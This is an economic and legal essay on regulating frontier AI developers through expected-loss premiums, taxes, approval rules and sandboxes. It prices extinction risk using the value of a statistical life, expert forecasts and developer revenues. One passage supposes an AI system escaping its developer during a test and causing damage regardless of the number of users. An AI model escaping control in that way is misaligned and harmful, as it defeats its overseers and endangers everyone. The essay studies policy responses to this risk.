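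Suppose society thinks the algorithm is equally likely to be harmless or to do 2 units of harm per person per user, while the developer gives the harmful case only a 5% chance. These beliefs produce the averages of 1 and 0.1 in the example. Suppose also that the two periods count equally, and that k is 100 and α is one-half, so a test on 25 people has a 50% chance of giving an answer.

Each tester brings society 100 of harm and 50 of benefit, a net loss of 50. If the test shows that the algorithm is harmless, releasing it to everyone in the second period is worth 5,000. Society believes there is an even chance that the algorithm is harmless, so the expected value of an answer is 2,500. On these figures, the best test uses six people and has an expected net gain of about 312.

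Under a tax of 100 per tester, the developer also loses 50 on each tester. But it is 95% sure that the result will be good, so it values an answer at 4,750 and tests 23 people. Society's expected gain falls to about 49.

To correct this, Guerreiro and colleagues add a term to the first-period tax:

β/(1 − β) × π(m) × N × (v_d − v_s)

β is the weight on the second period, π(m) is the chance that the test gives an answer, and v_d and v_s are what the developer and society think an answer is worth per person. For a test on six people, the term is about 551, which raises the tax from 600 to 1,151. To calculate it, the regulator would have to know that the developer was 95% confident. If the regulator simply asked, the developer could avoid the extra 551 by claiming to share society's fears.

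A regulator that can't observe developers' beliefs could tax them all at the same rate per tester. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best single rate is right only on average, so more optimistic developers test too much and less optimistic ones test too little.

### Testing followed by approval

The approval rule does not depend on what the developer believes. If society expects the benefits of an immediate release to exceed the harm, the regulator allows it. Otherwise, the regulator limits the test to the number of people society would choose. After the test, it approves the algorithm for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

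In the example, the regulator would set a limit of six people. It wouldn't need to know how optimistic the developer was, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and so wants to test on at least six. Each would therefore test on exactly six.

Guerreiro and colleagues note that financial regulators already do something similar. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on limited numbers of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted such "sandboxes". American and German authorities run comparable programmes for self-driving vehicles. Developers sometimes limit releases voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as the kind of testing they have in mind.

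### How far the result reaches premiums

An expected-loss premium is a tax on expected harm, so the failure of taxes on realised harm doesn't count against it. In the model, a tax on expected harm makes the developer withhold the harmful algorithm, but the developer still tests too much. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, states more plainly than the later abstract that taxes set in advance can align the developer's long-run decision with society's, but may first lead to too much experimentation.

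Much the same is true when the developer can't pay the whole tax. Guerreiro and colleagues analyse this case on the simpler assumption that the developer and society agree about the risk, and they cap the tax in each period at the developer's revenue for that period. A tax on realised harm then fails despite the agreement, because the developer ignores any damage beyond its revenue.

A tax on expected harm still leads to the right decision about final release. The limit matters only for algorithms whose expected harm exceeds their revenue, and society doesn't want those released. The tax would take all the revenue from them, so the developer would gain nothing by releasing them. But the developer would test too much. In the example, the tax on each tester would be 50 instead of 100, so testing would cost the developer nothing and it would test on all 100 people.

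That result depends on the government excusing the part of the tax that the developer can't pay from current revenue. A government collecting a premium in advance could block the test until it received the full amount. The developer in the running example could pay that amount from its assets.

A developer can't reverse some releases, such as publishing a model's weights, because it can't recall the copies. Guerreiro and colleagues represent such cases by setting β to zero, so that the second period no longer counts. The best approval rule is then to allow algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest.

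Setting β to zero also removes the testing term from the tax, because there is no later decision for a test to inform. If the harm doesn't affect the developer, a plain tax on expected harm then produces the same decisions as the approval rule. Guerreiro and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, which is an inference from their formula. It suggests that the case against a premium is weakest for releases that a developer can't undo, which include some of the most dangerous ones, and stronger for a model that the developer runs on its own computers and can switch off.

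Even in the testing problem, whether a tax fails depends on its form. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a discontinuous tax could reproduce the approval rule by charging nothing for the right number of users and taking all the developer's revenue for any other number. Their proof that taxes fail therefore applies to a tax with a constant rate per user. But the discontinuous tax is effectively a permission rule, and the regulator must work out the right number of users before writing it.

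Guerreiro and colleagues also discuss a contrary result. By their account, Joshua Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2025) examines the choice between technologies with uncertain harms and finds that an unrestricted tax set in advance achieves the best outcome. They attribute the difference to their own assumption that developers have private beliefs about harm. In their model, those beliefs distort a tax on expected harm mainly by changing how much developers test, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

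### What the regulator has to know

The model assumes that the regulator knows how much people benefit from the algorithm. Suppose the regulator in the example thought the benefit was 50 per user when it was really 120. It would reject a release that was worth 20 per user to society. Under a tax of 100, the developer would go ahead because it could see what customers were willing to pay.

That advantage becomes a disadvantage if the developer overestimates its earnings. In the running example, a developer might expect $150bn from a run that would earn only $40bn. It would spend $30bn on precautions, pay the $20bn premium and go ahead, and society would lose $10bn. A regulator could prevent this by refusing permission, but only if it could forecast the developer's revenue better than the developer could. The developer's investors would bear the loss, so they have a strong reason to check the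 forecast.

Guerreiro and colleagues accept that the best policy depends on who knows more. They think a tax on realised harm can work well if developers understand the risks much better than regulators and the two sides mostly agree. They see American reliance on liability as suited to those conditions, and European bans and sandboxes as closer to their own rule.

The model also leaves out the decision to develop the algorithm, because the algorithm already exists when the model begins. Suppose an algorithm would bring 100 users 50 each and do 40 of harm per user. The regulator would approve it, because society gains 1,000. But the developer would earn 5,000, so it would have been willing to spend up to 5,000 to create something worth only 1,000 to society. A tax on expected harm would reduce its earnings to 1,000, so it would spend no more than that. Approval without a charge leaves the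 remaining risk unpriced, as a negligence rule or a licence does.

The developer in the model can't make its algorithm safer either. A regulator that only asked whether benefits exceeded harm would approve even the careless run in the running example. To secure the precautions, the regulator would have to make them a condition of approval, which, as with a licence, requires knowing about them first.

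The benefit of a small test also depends on harm rising with the number of users. That assumption is reasonable for an algorithm that spreads false information. But an AI system that escaped from its developer during a test could do as much damage with six users as with six million, so limiting the number of testers would offer little protection. The regulator would instead have to decide before allowing any test whether the developer could contain the system.

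### Prices against quantities

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares two ways a planner can get a firm to produce something desirable, such as clean air, when the planner doesn't know exactly what it costs the firm. If the planner orders a fixed amount, the firm produces it even if the cost turns out to be very high. If the planner offers a fixed price, the firm adjusts to its actual costs, but the planner can't be sure how much the firm will produce.

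Weitzman's example of a case for orders is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Paying a set price per flight would find the cheapest planes, but too few might turn up. His general rule gives the advantage of a price over an order as approximately

σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² measures the planner's uncertainty about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is how fast marginal cost rises with each unit, and B″, which is negative, is how fast the benefit of another unit changes. The order is better than a price when the benefit of another unit falls faster than its cost rises.

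Suppose a regulator wants an AI developer to do 100 units of safety work, the amount at which the regulator expects another unit to be worth what it costs. Marginal cost rises by 1 with each unit, but it is equally likely to be 10 higher or lower than the regulator expects. At a fixed price, the developer would do either 90 or 110 units. The table compares this with ordering 100 units and with a price schedule that pays the developer the full value of each unit.

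| Average gain compared with ordering 100 units | Benefit of another unit falls by 4 per unit | Benefit of another unit falls by 0.5 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | −150 | 25 |
| Price schedule that follows the benefit | 10 | 33 |

The fixed price does badly when the harm from a shortfall in safety is much greater than the savings from doing less work, which may well be true of precautions against an AI catastrophe. The schedule does best in both cases, because the developer knows its costs and now also faces the full value of each unit of safety.

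This is essentially Kaplow and Shavell's reply to Weitzman. A tax can follow the harm curve instead of having a single rate. Weitzman recognised that the ideal instrument would be a schedule, but he compared only one price with one quantity because he thought more complicated instructions would be expensive to draw up and hard to understand. With only a few frontier developers facing charges of billions of dollars, that expense would probably be worthwhile.

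Weitzman's rule is therefore a reason to prefer permission over a flat charge, such as a fixed sum per unit of training compute, but not over a premium that falls by $80bn when the developer removes $80bn of expected loss. The agency has to know the harm curve to set such a premium. But Weitzman points out that choosing the right quantity generally takes the same information as choosing the right price, so a regulator doesn't avoid this requirement by issuing orders.

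He finds that prices have another advantage when many firms with different costs make the same thing, because a single price shifts production to those with the lowest costs. This benefit grows with the number of firms and shrinks if their costs rise and fall together. It is probably small for AI, since frontier AI has few developers and they use similar technology.

### The legal case for regulation in advance

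In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026), who teaches at Yale Law School, studies American accident law and reaches a conclusion similar to that of Guerreiro and colleagues. He defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers but thinks liability can't be the main way to control the most dangerous systems, partly because it discourages developers from looking for danger.

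A company that tests its product and finds a problem creates evidence that victims can use in court. The records may help them show that the product caused their injuries and that the company knew about the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products are tempted to avoid testing for the same reason, but regulators often require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks this temptation is especially worrying in AI because so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies creating them.

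He illustrates the judgment-proof problem with a company that has less than $1tn in assets and can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1tn under the safer method and $5tn under the more profitable one. Strict liability gives the company no reason to choose the safer method, while a negligence rule gives it some.

Liability could make a developer more reckless after an accident. A company facing a ruinous judgment might rush out another risky model to try to earn enough to survive, because it would have little left to lose if that model also caused harm. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection and fears that developers in financial trouble would do it.

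Legislatures could reduce these problems without requiring permission. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that failed to investigate and disclose the harm they caused, or that didn't hire independent evaluators. Directors might become personally liable if the company caused a catastrophe after neglecting a precaution that a comparable developer had used. He doubts these changes would be enough. He thinks the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and give government officials or independent private experts the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

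He has changed his mind since 2024, when he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because AI didn't yet have highly dangerous capabilities. He now writes that those capabilities are emerging.

Most of his objections are to payments after the harm, so they count less against a premium. A company close to bankruptcy couldn't gamble on another dangerous run if it first had to pay the run's expected loss. In his $1tn and $5tn example, an expected-loss premium would be $10bn for the safer release and $50bn for the riskier one, so the developer would choose the riskier release only if it earned at least $40bn more.

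His point about testing is harder to answer, because a premium that rises with bad results also discourages developers from looking for them. Even if the agency charged an average rate for untested models, it would still depend on the developer to test thoroughly and report honestly. A legal duty to test, with outsiders checking the work, addresses this directly. The government could impose this duty and still charge for risk, using the test results to help set the premium.

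## How large the charge would be

The running example uses a 1% or 0.2% chance of a harm costing $10tn. An agency setting real premiums would have to estimate both the chance and the harm. For extinction, it would need to put a price on the lives of everyone on Earth and estimate how much one training run raises the risk.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments already price lives when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10m, and on average one of them would be saved. Economists call that $10m the value of a statistical life. American agencies use about $10m or more, according to the Stanford economist Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

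The simplest way to price extinction is to multiply this value by the 8 billion people alive. The $10m figure reflects American incomes, and people in poorer countries have less to spend on safety, so the table also uses a world average of $1m. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.

| Chance of extinction | Cost at $1m a life | Cost at $10m a life |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $8 quadrillion | $80 quadrillion |
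| 1 in 1,000 | $8tn | $80tn |
| 1 in 100,000 | $80bn | $800bn |
| 1 in a million | $8bn | $80bn |

Very small chances of extinction therefore produce large premiums. At $1m a life, a 1 in 400,000 chance of extinction would carry a premium of $20bn, the same as the careful developer's. Extinction would add as much to a premium as the $10tn disaster if it were 800 times less likely.

### Why the price is shaky

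The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, and it makes less sense for large ones. At $10m a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Jones points out that this is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000. Avoiding a 10% chance would be worth $1m, which most people could never raise. Yet many of them would refuse to take that risk for $1m, and most people would not accept certain death for any payment.

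This objection is weaker for a single run with a low risk. At the values in the table, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction costs each person between $1 and $10, and people do make choices about risks of that size. But when they make those choices, they expect other people to live on if they die. Someone who pays for a safer car expects his children to outlive him, and might pay far more to avoid a risk that would kill them too.

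The price also depends on whose deaths the agency counts and whether it values them equally. If it valued every life in the world at $10m, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. If it counted only the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the figure would be $3.4 quadrillion. Lower values for poorer people reflect what they could pay for their own safety, but here the developer would be paying for a risk that those people never agreed to take.

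Future generations are missing. Jones shows how to include them by adding the value of their lives to that of people alive now. In one version, he counts as many future people as there are living people and values each future person twice as much, because a living adult has already lived about half of his life. This triples the loss, so extinction would cost between $24 quadrillion and $240 quadrillion.

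Counting the trillions of people who might live in the future would raise the price so far that almost any chance of extinction would outweigh a run's benefits. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on that reasoning, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. A premium based only on living people would follow their advice, but it would still depend on the choice between $1m and $10m.

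### What researchers and forecasters expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asked them how likely future progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or cause "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer in December 2024 was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A year earlier, they were 5% and 16.2%. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026.

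AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. It probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which have published less at those venues in recent years. The answers also varied widely. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, according to the figures in Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

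The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event on the subject at Harvard a similar question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, probably in part because people who were already worried chose to attend.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel about the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel gave one set of forecasts for a world where AI remains a capable assistant, and another for a world where, by 2030, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers.

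| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both groups gave a median estimate of 10%, but for different events. AI Impacts set no deadline and included permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. An agency that multiplied the AI Impacts figure by the value of every life on Earth would count some survivors as dead. The Institute's question is easier to price because it specifies deaths, although it doesn't distinguish a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity from one that kills everyone.

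The panel's medians also don't show how much the experts disagree. In an earlier analysis of all the panel's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### From all of AI to one training run

These figures cover the risk from every AI system built over decades, not from a single training run. At $1m a life, a 10% chance of extinction has an expected cost of $800tn. An agency that charged this sum for each run would collect the total expected cost many times over.

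A run's added risk is the chance of catastrophe if the run goes ahead minus the chance if it doesn't. One way to estimate this is to divide the extra risk from rapid progress among the runs that make such progress possible.

1. The median expert gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid.
2. The chance is 2% if progress is slow, so rapid progress adds 8 percentage points.
3. Suppose 100 large runs account for the difference and contribute equally. Each adds 0.08 points, or a chance of 1 in 1,250.
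4. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, which costs $800tn at $1m a life. Each run's expected loss is therefore $640bn, or $6.4tn at $10m a life.

Even the lower figure is well above the $150bn the developer in the running example would earn. But the lower figure depends heavily on the assumption that 100 runs contribute to the risk. If 1,000 runs contributed, the charge for each would be $64bn. The forecasts also cover runs that might take place as late as the 2090s, so dividing the whole risk among a few runs in the 2020s would charge today's developers for other people's decisions.

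Equal shares are crude as well, because a run that produces a new dangerous capability probably adds more risk than one that copies an existing model. Some of the danger comes from how people use a model after training. The agency could give some runs larger shares, but it would need evidence about each run.

Suppose two competing developers plan equally dangerous runs, either of which would cause the same disaster. Each could truthfully say that its run adds no risk, because the other would cause the disaster anyway. If the agency accepted both arguments, it would charge neither developer. It should instead compare the risk with both runs to the risk with neither, and divide the difference between the developers.

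The forecasts may also include the effect of policies that don't exist yet. The Institute reports that some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. If those rules included a premium, the agency would be setting it with forecasts that already included the reduction in risk it was meant to achieve.

Trout's survey would avoid the conversion by asking respondents directly about the risk from a model trained on a given amount of compute. They would then have to judge whether the risk from one training run was closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If each life is valued at $1m, the extinction premium would be $8tn for the first risk and $80bn for the second. Respondents would have no record of similar runs ending in catastrophe to check their answers against.

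### Why more evidence may not produce agreement

Estimating the risk of a catastrophe is hard even when some records exist, as in virus research. Farquhar and colleagues describe how analysts estimate the chance that a laboratory accident will start a pandemic. The analysts list the events that would have to happen, then estimate the probability of each using past accidents and models of how diseases spread.

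The accident records are incomplete, and past failure rates may not apply to today's laboratories. Safety equipment has improved over several decades, but countries with less experience regulating such work have been building new laboratories. Some steps also can't be tested, since researchers can't release a new strain to see whether it would spread through a large population. Farquhar and colleagues say that numerical estimates are still possible but lead to disagreement.

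Modest differences in the estimates for each step can produce a large difference in the final probability. Suppose a pandemic requires a worker to become infected, the infection to leave the laboratory, the virus to spread widely and the public health response to fail. If one expert's estimate for each step is three times another's, the first expert's final probability will be 81 times the second's.

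Experts can also produce different totals because they count different risks. Gryphon Scientific's study of the H5N1 experiments estimated the risk from accidents and from some kinds of deliberate misuse, but not the risk that someone would misuse the published findings. An agency that took Gryphon's total as the whole risk would charge too little, even if every number were correct.

Farquhar and colleagues still prefer explicit estimates because people can examine and dispute them. A funder that refuses to estimate the risk has to judge it anyway when deciding whether to pay for the work.

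Analysts of AI catastrophe have even fewer records. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute held a structured debate between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical one. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap is wider than it would be between typical experts. But an agency would still have to decide whom to believe, and a premium based on the first figure would be about 170 times as large as one based on the second.

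### What a wrong estimate costs

In the running example, the agency can misestimate the risk by quite a lot without changing what the developer does. The table assumes that the agency's estimates of the risk with and without precautions are off by the same proportion.

| Agency's estimate compared with the true risk | Premium without precautions ($bn) | Premium with precautions ($bn) | What the developer does | Society's gain ($bn) |
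|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 | 2 | Runs without precautions | 50 |
| Half | 50 | 10 | Runs with precautions | 100 |
| Correct | 100 | 20 | Runs with precautions | 100 |
| Five times | 500 | 100 | Runs with precautions | 100 |
| Ten times | 1,000 | 200 | Abandons the run | 0 |

A tenfold overestimate therefore costs society the whole $100bn it would have gained, and a tenfold underestimate costs it $50bn.

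The developer makes the right choice as long as the agency's estimate is between 0.375 and 6 times the true risk, a 16-fold range. Below that range, precautions save the developer less than they cost. Above it, the premium and the precautions together cost more than the $150bn the run would earn.

That margin is wide, but it doesn't cover the disagreement among AI researchers, whose upper-quartile answer is 25 times the lower-quartile one. If the agency used one of those figures when the other was right, it would make one of the two mistakes in the table. Even with the fivefold gap between the forecasting panel's slow and rapid scenarios, an agency that used the lower figure when the higher one was right would set premiums too low to induce the precautions. The opposite mistake would stay within the margin.

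The margin also depends on how much the run would earn. If it would earn only $60bn, society would gain $10bn from it with precautions, and an estimate more than 1.5 times too high would stop it. Underestimates can also cost more than $50bn. A developer expecting to earn $20bn would accept a $10bn premium and go ahead without precautions, even if the true expected loss were $100bn. Society would then lose $80bn on a run that should not have gone ahead.

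An agency that relied on a survey and trusted every respondent equally should base the premium, before any loading, on the mean answer rather than the median. In the 2023 survey the mean was more than three times the median, because some researchers gave very high answers. By the next survey, little more than a year later, the median had doubled while the mean had risen by only about an eighth, so premiums would have risen much more if they were based on the median.

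### Jones on how much to spend

Multiplying probability by harm gives the size of the danger, but not how much it is worth spending to reduce it. Jones tries to estimate that amount. He was struck that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

His model has one typical person, who divides his income between consumption and reducing the chance of extinction. He should keep spending on safety until another dollar would bring him as much benefit if he consumed it. This gives the formula

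s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income to spend on safety, and δ is the remaining chance of extinction. V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10m and consumption is $56,000 a year, V is about 180. The new term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

If a 1% increase in spending reduced the risk by only 0.01%, and the risk was 1%, the right side would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Society should then spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

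The formula improves on simple multiplication in two ways. It accounts for how much the money would achieve, so if spending would achieve little, the best amount may be zero however many lives are at stake. It also accounts for people's limited incomes and the fact that each further sacrifice hurts more than the last.

In Jones's baseline, AI carries a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade or so. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. In the March 2025 version, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he counts future people as described above, the recommended spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

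He also ran 10 million simulations that varied assumptions such as the chance of extinction (0% to 2%) and the value of a life ($5m to $15m). The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in a third of them, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310bn a year.

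The baseline result is hard to reconcile with its own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about 1.58 years of income and lowers their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a person's remaining life, after allowing for the ten-year wait, at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth only 0.4 years. On these figures, the programme costs about four times the value of the lives it would be expected to save.

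The reason seems to be that the model compares the loss of one year's consumption with the benefit of ten years' spending. If it counted the cost of all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline would save only about 42 cents' worth of expected life, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Spending 15.8% would then be best if the chance of extinction were 10% instead of 1%. The simulations use the same method, so their average is probably too high as well.

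This error does not undermine the formula's main lesson, that the case for spending depends on how well the spending works. Jones had to guess this, since nobody knows how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove. His numbers also measure something different from a premium. He assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In the running example, that spending is the $30bn for precautions. The $20bn premium is a charge for the risk that remains afterwards, and it helps determine whether the run should happen at all.

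A simpler calculation still gives some support to his minimum of 1% of GDP. Spending that much, $310bn a year, would total $3.1tn over ten years. With each American life valued at $10m and no other lives counted, the spending would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1,100. If every life in the world were valued at $1m, a reduction of about 1 in 2,600 would be enough.

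## When the charge exceeds what developers earn

A premium makes a developer more careful only if the developer can still make money after paying it. If the premium includes the risk of extinction, it could easily exceed everything the developer earns.

### What developers earn

The best figures are Anthropic's, because the company had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. It took in $16.96bn in the three months to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Four such quarters would bring in about $68bn. Next year's revenue could be higher, since the third quarter's was 47% above the second's. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that growth was slowing, and the nine-month total implies that revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter.

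In September, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) repeated a figure of nearly $70bn that Axios had obtained from unnamed sources. The true number was about $50bn, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. OpenAI had told investors that revenue was up 70%, and the higher figure came from applying that growth to an earlier estimate of $40bn. If revenue rose 70% to reach $50bn, it started at about $29bn. Even the corrected figure is weaker evidence than Anthropic's, because it projects a full year from a shorter period and OpenAI hasn't published its accounts.

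The table shows the yearly chance of extinction at which an expected-loss charge would equal each sum. The two prices of extinction come from valuing each of the world's 8 billion lives at $10m and at $1m.

| Sum | $bn | Extinction at $80 quadrillion | Extinction at $8 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter times four | 70 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 110,000 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, September | 50 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 160,000 |
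| Anthropic's operating profit, second quarter times four | 3.9 | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 2.1 million |

The last row is there because revenue overstates what a developer can afford. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567m in the third. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) adds that Anthropic had committed $895.4bn to computing and infrastructure, including $70bn due within a year.

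Expert forecasts are mostly above these thresholds. If AI progress is slow, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 0.08% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030. At $1m a life, that is an expected loss of $640bn. Five developers sharing it equally over four years would each pay $32bn a year. That is a little under half of Anthropic's revenue, but about eight times its profit in the table. If progress is rapid, the forecast is 1% and each would pay $400bn a year.

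### Why a high enough price is a ban

Suppose a training run would earn a developer $70bn. A charge of $71bn would make the run unprofitable, so the developer wouldn't go ahead, and a charge of $71tn would have the same effect. In both cases the government collects nothing, and the result is the same as if it had banned the run.

Some disagreements about pricing stop mattering once the charge exceeds what developers earn. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, for example, no developer could pay the charge whether the agency valued a life at $1m or $10m.

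A developer might pay more than this year's revenue if it expected much higher profits later. Anthropic's IPO price valued it at about $1.5tn, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But a charge of $70bn every year, discounted at 5%, has a present value of $1.4tn, nearly all of that valuation.

Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar result in their model of testing and release. Once the test results are in, the best tax per user is either zero or the full price of the product. If society expects the algorithm to do more good than harm, the regulator charges nothing and the developer releases it to everyone. Otherwise the tax takes all the revenue. The developer would then break even whatever it did, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it withdraws, which a slightly higher tax would ensure.

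The tax has only two useful levels because the developer can't change the algorithm's dangers and can only decide whether to release it. When a developer can take precautions, as in the running example, intermediate charges are also useful because they can reward those precautions without stopping the run.

An advocate of pricing could accept all this and say that the charge has worked. An activity should stop if it earns less than the cost of the harm it is expected to do, just as a factory should close if its profits are smaller than the damage it does to a fishery. Unlike a simple ban, the charge also gives the developer a way to resume work. If a catastrophe is valued at $8 quadrillion, a developer that reduced its yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would cut its charge from $800bn to $8bn and could reopen.

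However, the developer would have to convince the agency that the risk had fallen that far. AI developers have no operating record like the nuclear industry's, so few could return this way until somebody works out how to measure such small risks.

### Benefits that developers don't capture

The factory argument assumes that the developer's earnings measure what its product is worth. Earnings usually understate that, because many customers would pay more than the price. OpenAI said in August that its products reached more than a billion people a week, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. Revenue of $50bn a year works out to at most $50 per user, including what businesses pay.

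A hypothetical developer of that size has yearly costs of $40bn, and its users each gain $100 a year more than they pay. Its models have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction each year, and extinction is priced at $8 quadrillion.

| In $bn a year | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue less costs | 10 | 10 |
| Users' benefit beyond what they pay | 0 | 100 |
| Expected harm, charged in full | −80 | −80 |
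| Total | −70 | 30 |

The charge closes a business worth $30bn a year to society. It would close the business at any risk above 1 in 800,000, although society would be better off with the business until the risk reached about 1 in 73,000.

The developer could try to raise its prices. If every user would pay another $100, an increase of $70 would cover the loss and let the business survive, and the people who benefit from the risk would pay for it. This could work if competition had been holding prices down and every competitor faced a similar charge. A monopolist couldn't recover the charge this way, because it already sets the price that earns it the most. But its users also keep less of the benefit. If what users would pay ranged evenly from nothing to some maximum, and serving them cost nothing, the most profitable single price would capture two-thirds of the benefit to those who bought.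 On $50bn of revenue, the users would keep $25bn rather than $100bn. The business would then cost society $45bn a year, so closing it would be right.

The objection therefore depends on how much of AI's benefit developers don't capture, which nobody has measured well. It is strongest for benefits to people who aren't customers, since developers can't capture those benefits by raising prices.

An agency could subtract such benefits from the charge. In the table, a $100bn credit would turn the $80bn charge into a $20bn payment to the developer. A government would struggle to defend paying a company that it thought had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. The government could instead compare total benefits with total harm and let the business operate without a charge, as Guerreiro and colleagues' rule would.

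Their model avoids the problem by assuming that the developer captures everything its users gain. If it captured only half, a full harm charge and their tax, which is either zero or the full price, would lead to different outcomes. For example, an algorithm might be worth 50 to each user, sell for 25 and do 40 of harm. A charge of 40 would keep it off the market because the developer earns only 25, but their regulator would set the tax at zero because the net gain is 10.

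### Lives saved by medicine

The largest benefit that developers don't capture might be medical. Hindustan Times reported that after Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about losing his father to a disease that later became curable and about how AI could speed up medical progress.

A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80,000 lives. If the same models saved more than 80,000 lives a year, they would save more people than they could be expected to kill, whatever value the agency put on a life.

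Critics could dispute this entry in several ways. It should count only the lives lost by stopping the run, and a safer model might produce the same treatment later. If the treatment would save 200,000 people a year, a one-year delay would cause more deaths than the run was expected to cause, but a three-month delay would cause fewer, at 50,000. Laboratories, clinical trials and hospitals also deserve part of the credit. Where drug companies already pay the developer for its help, the developer's revenue includes some of the benefit, so the agency would have to avoid counting it twice.

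The two kinds of death may not be equivalent either. A treatment mostly helps people who are already ill, and often old, while extinction would also kill their children and prevent every later generation. Someone who counted future people would want far more than 80,000 lives saved. But supporters of the medical case can fairly object to an agency that accepts speculative estimates of harm while demanding clinical evidence of benefits.

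### Paying later or in shares

A government that didn't want the charge to put developers out of business could make it easier to pay, for example by collecting it in instalments. If the risk comes from operating a model, a yearly premium for that year's risk is the right price anyway. But if the risk comes from the training run itself, collecting the premium in instalments means lending the developer the unpaid part.

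The developer might go out of business before it repays the debt. In the running example, precautions would cut each of the ten yearly instalments from $10bn to $2bn. A developer that expected to fail after three years would save only $24bn by taking them, less than the $30bn they cost. The government could require collateral or rank its claim ahead of other creditors'.

A developer could also pay in shares. Faivre and Cen cite a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes that would give the public part-ownership of generative AI firms. Shares worth $70bn would be about 4.7% of Anthropic at the offer price. Existing owners would bear the cost, but the company would keep its cash. If the annual charge and the company's value stayed the same, the state would own about 38% after ten years.

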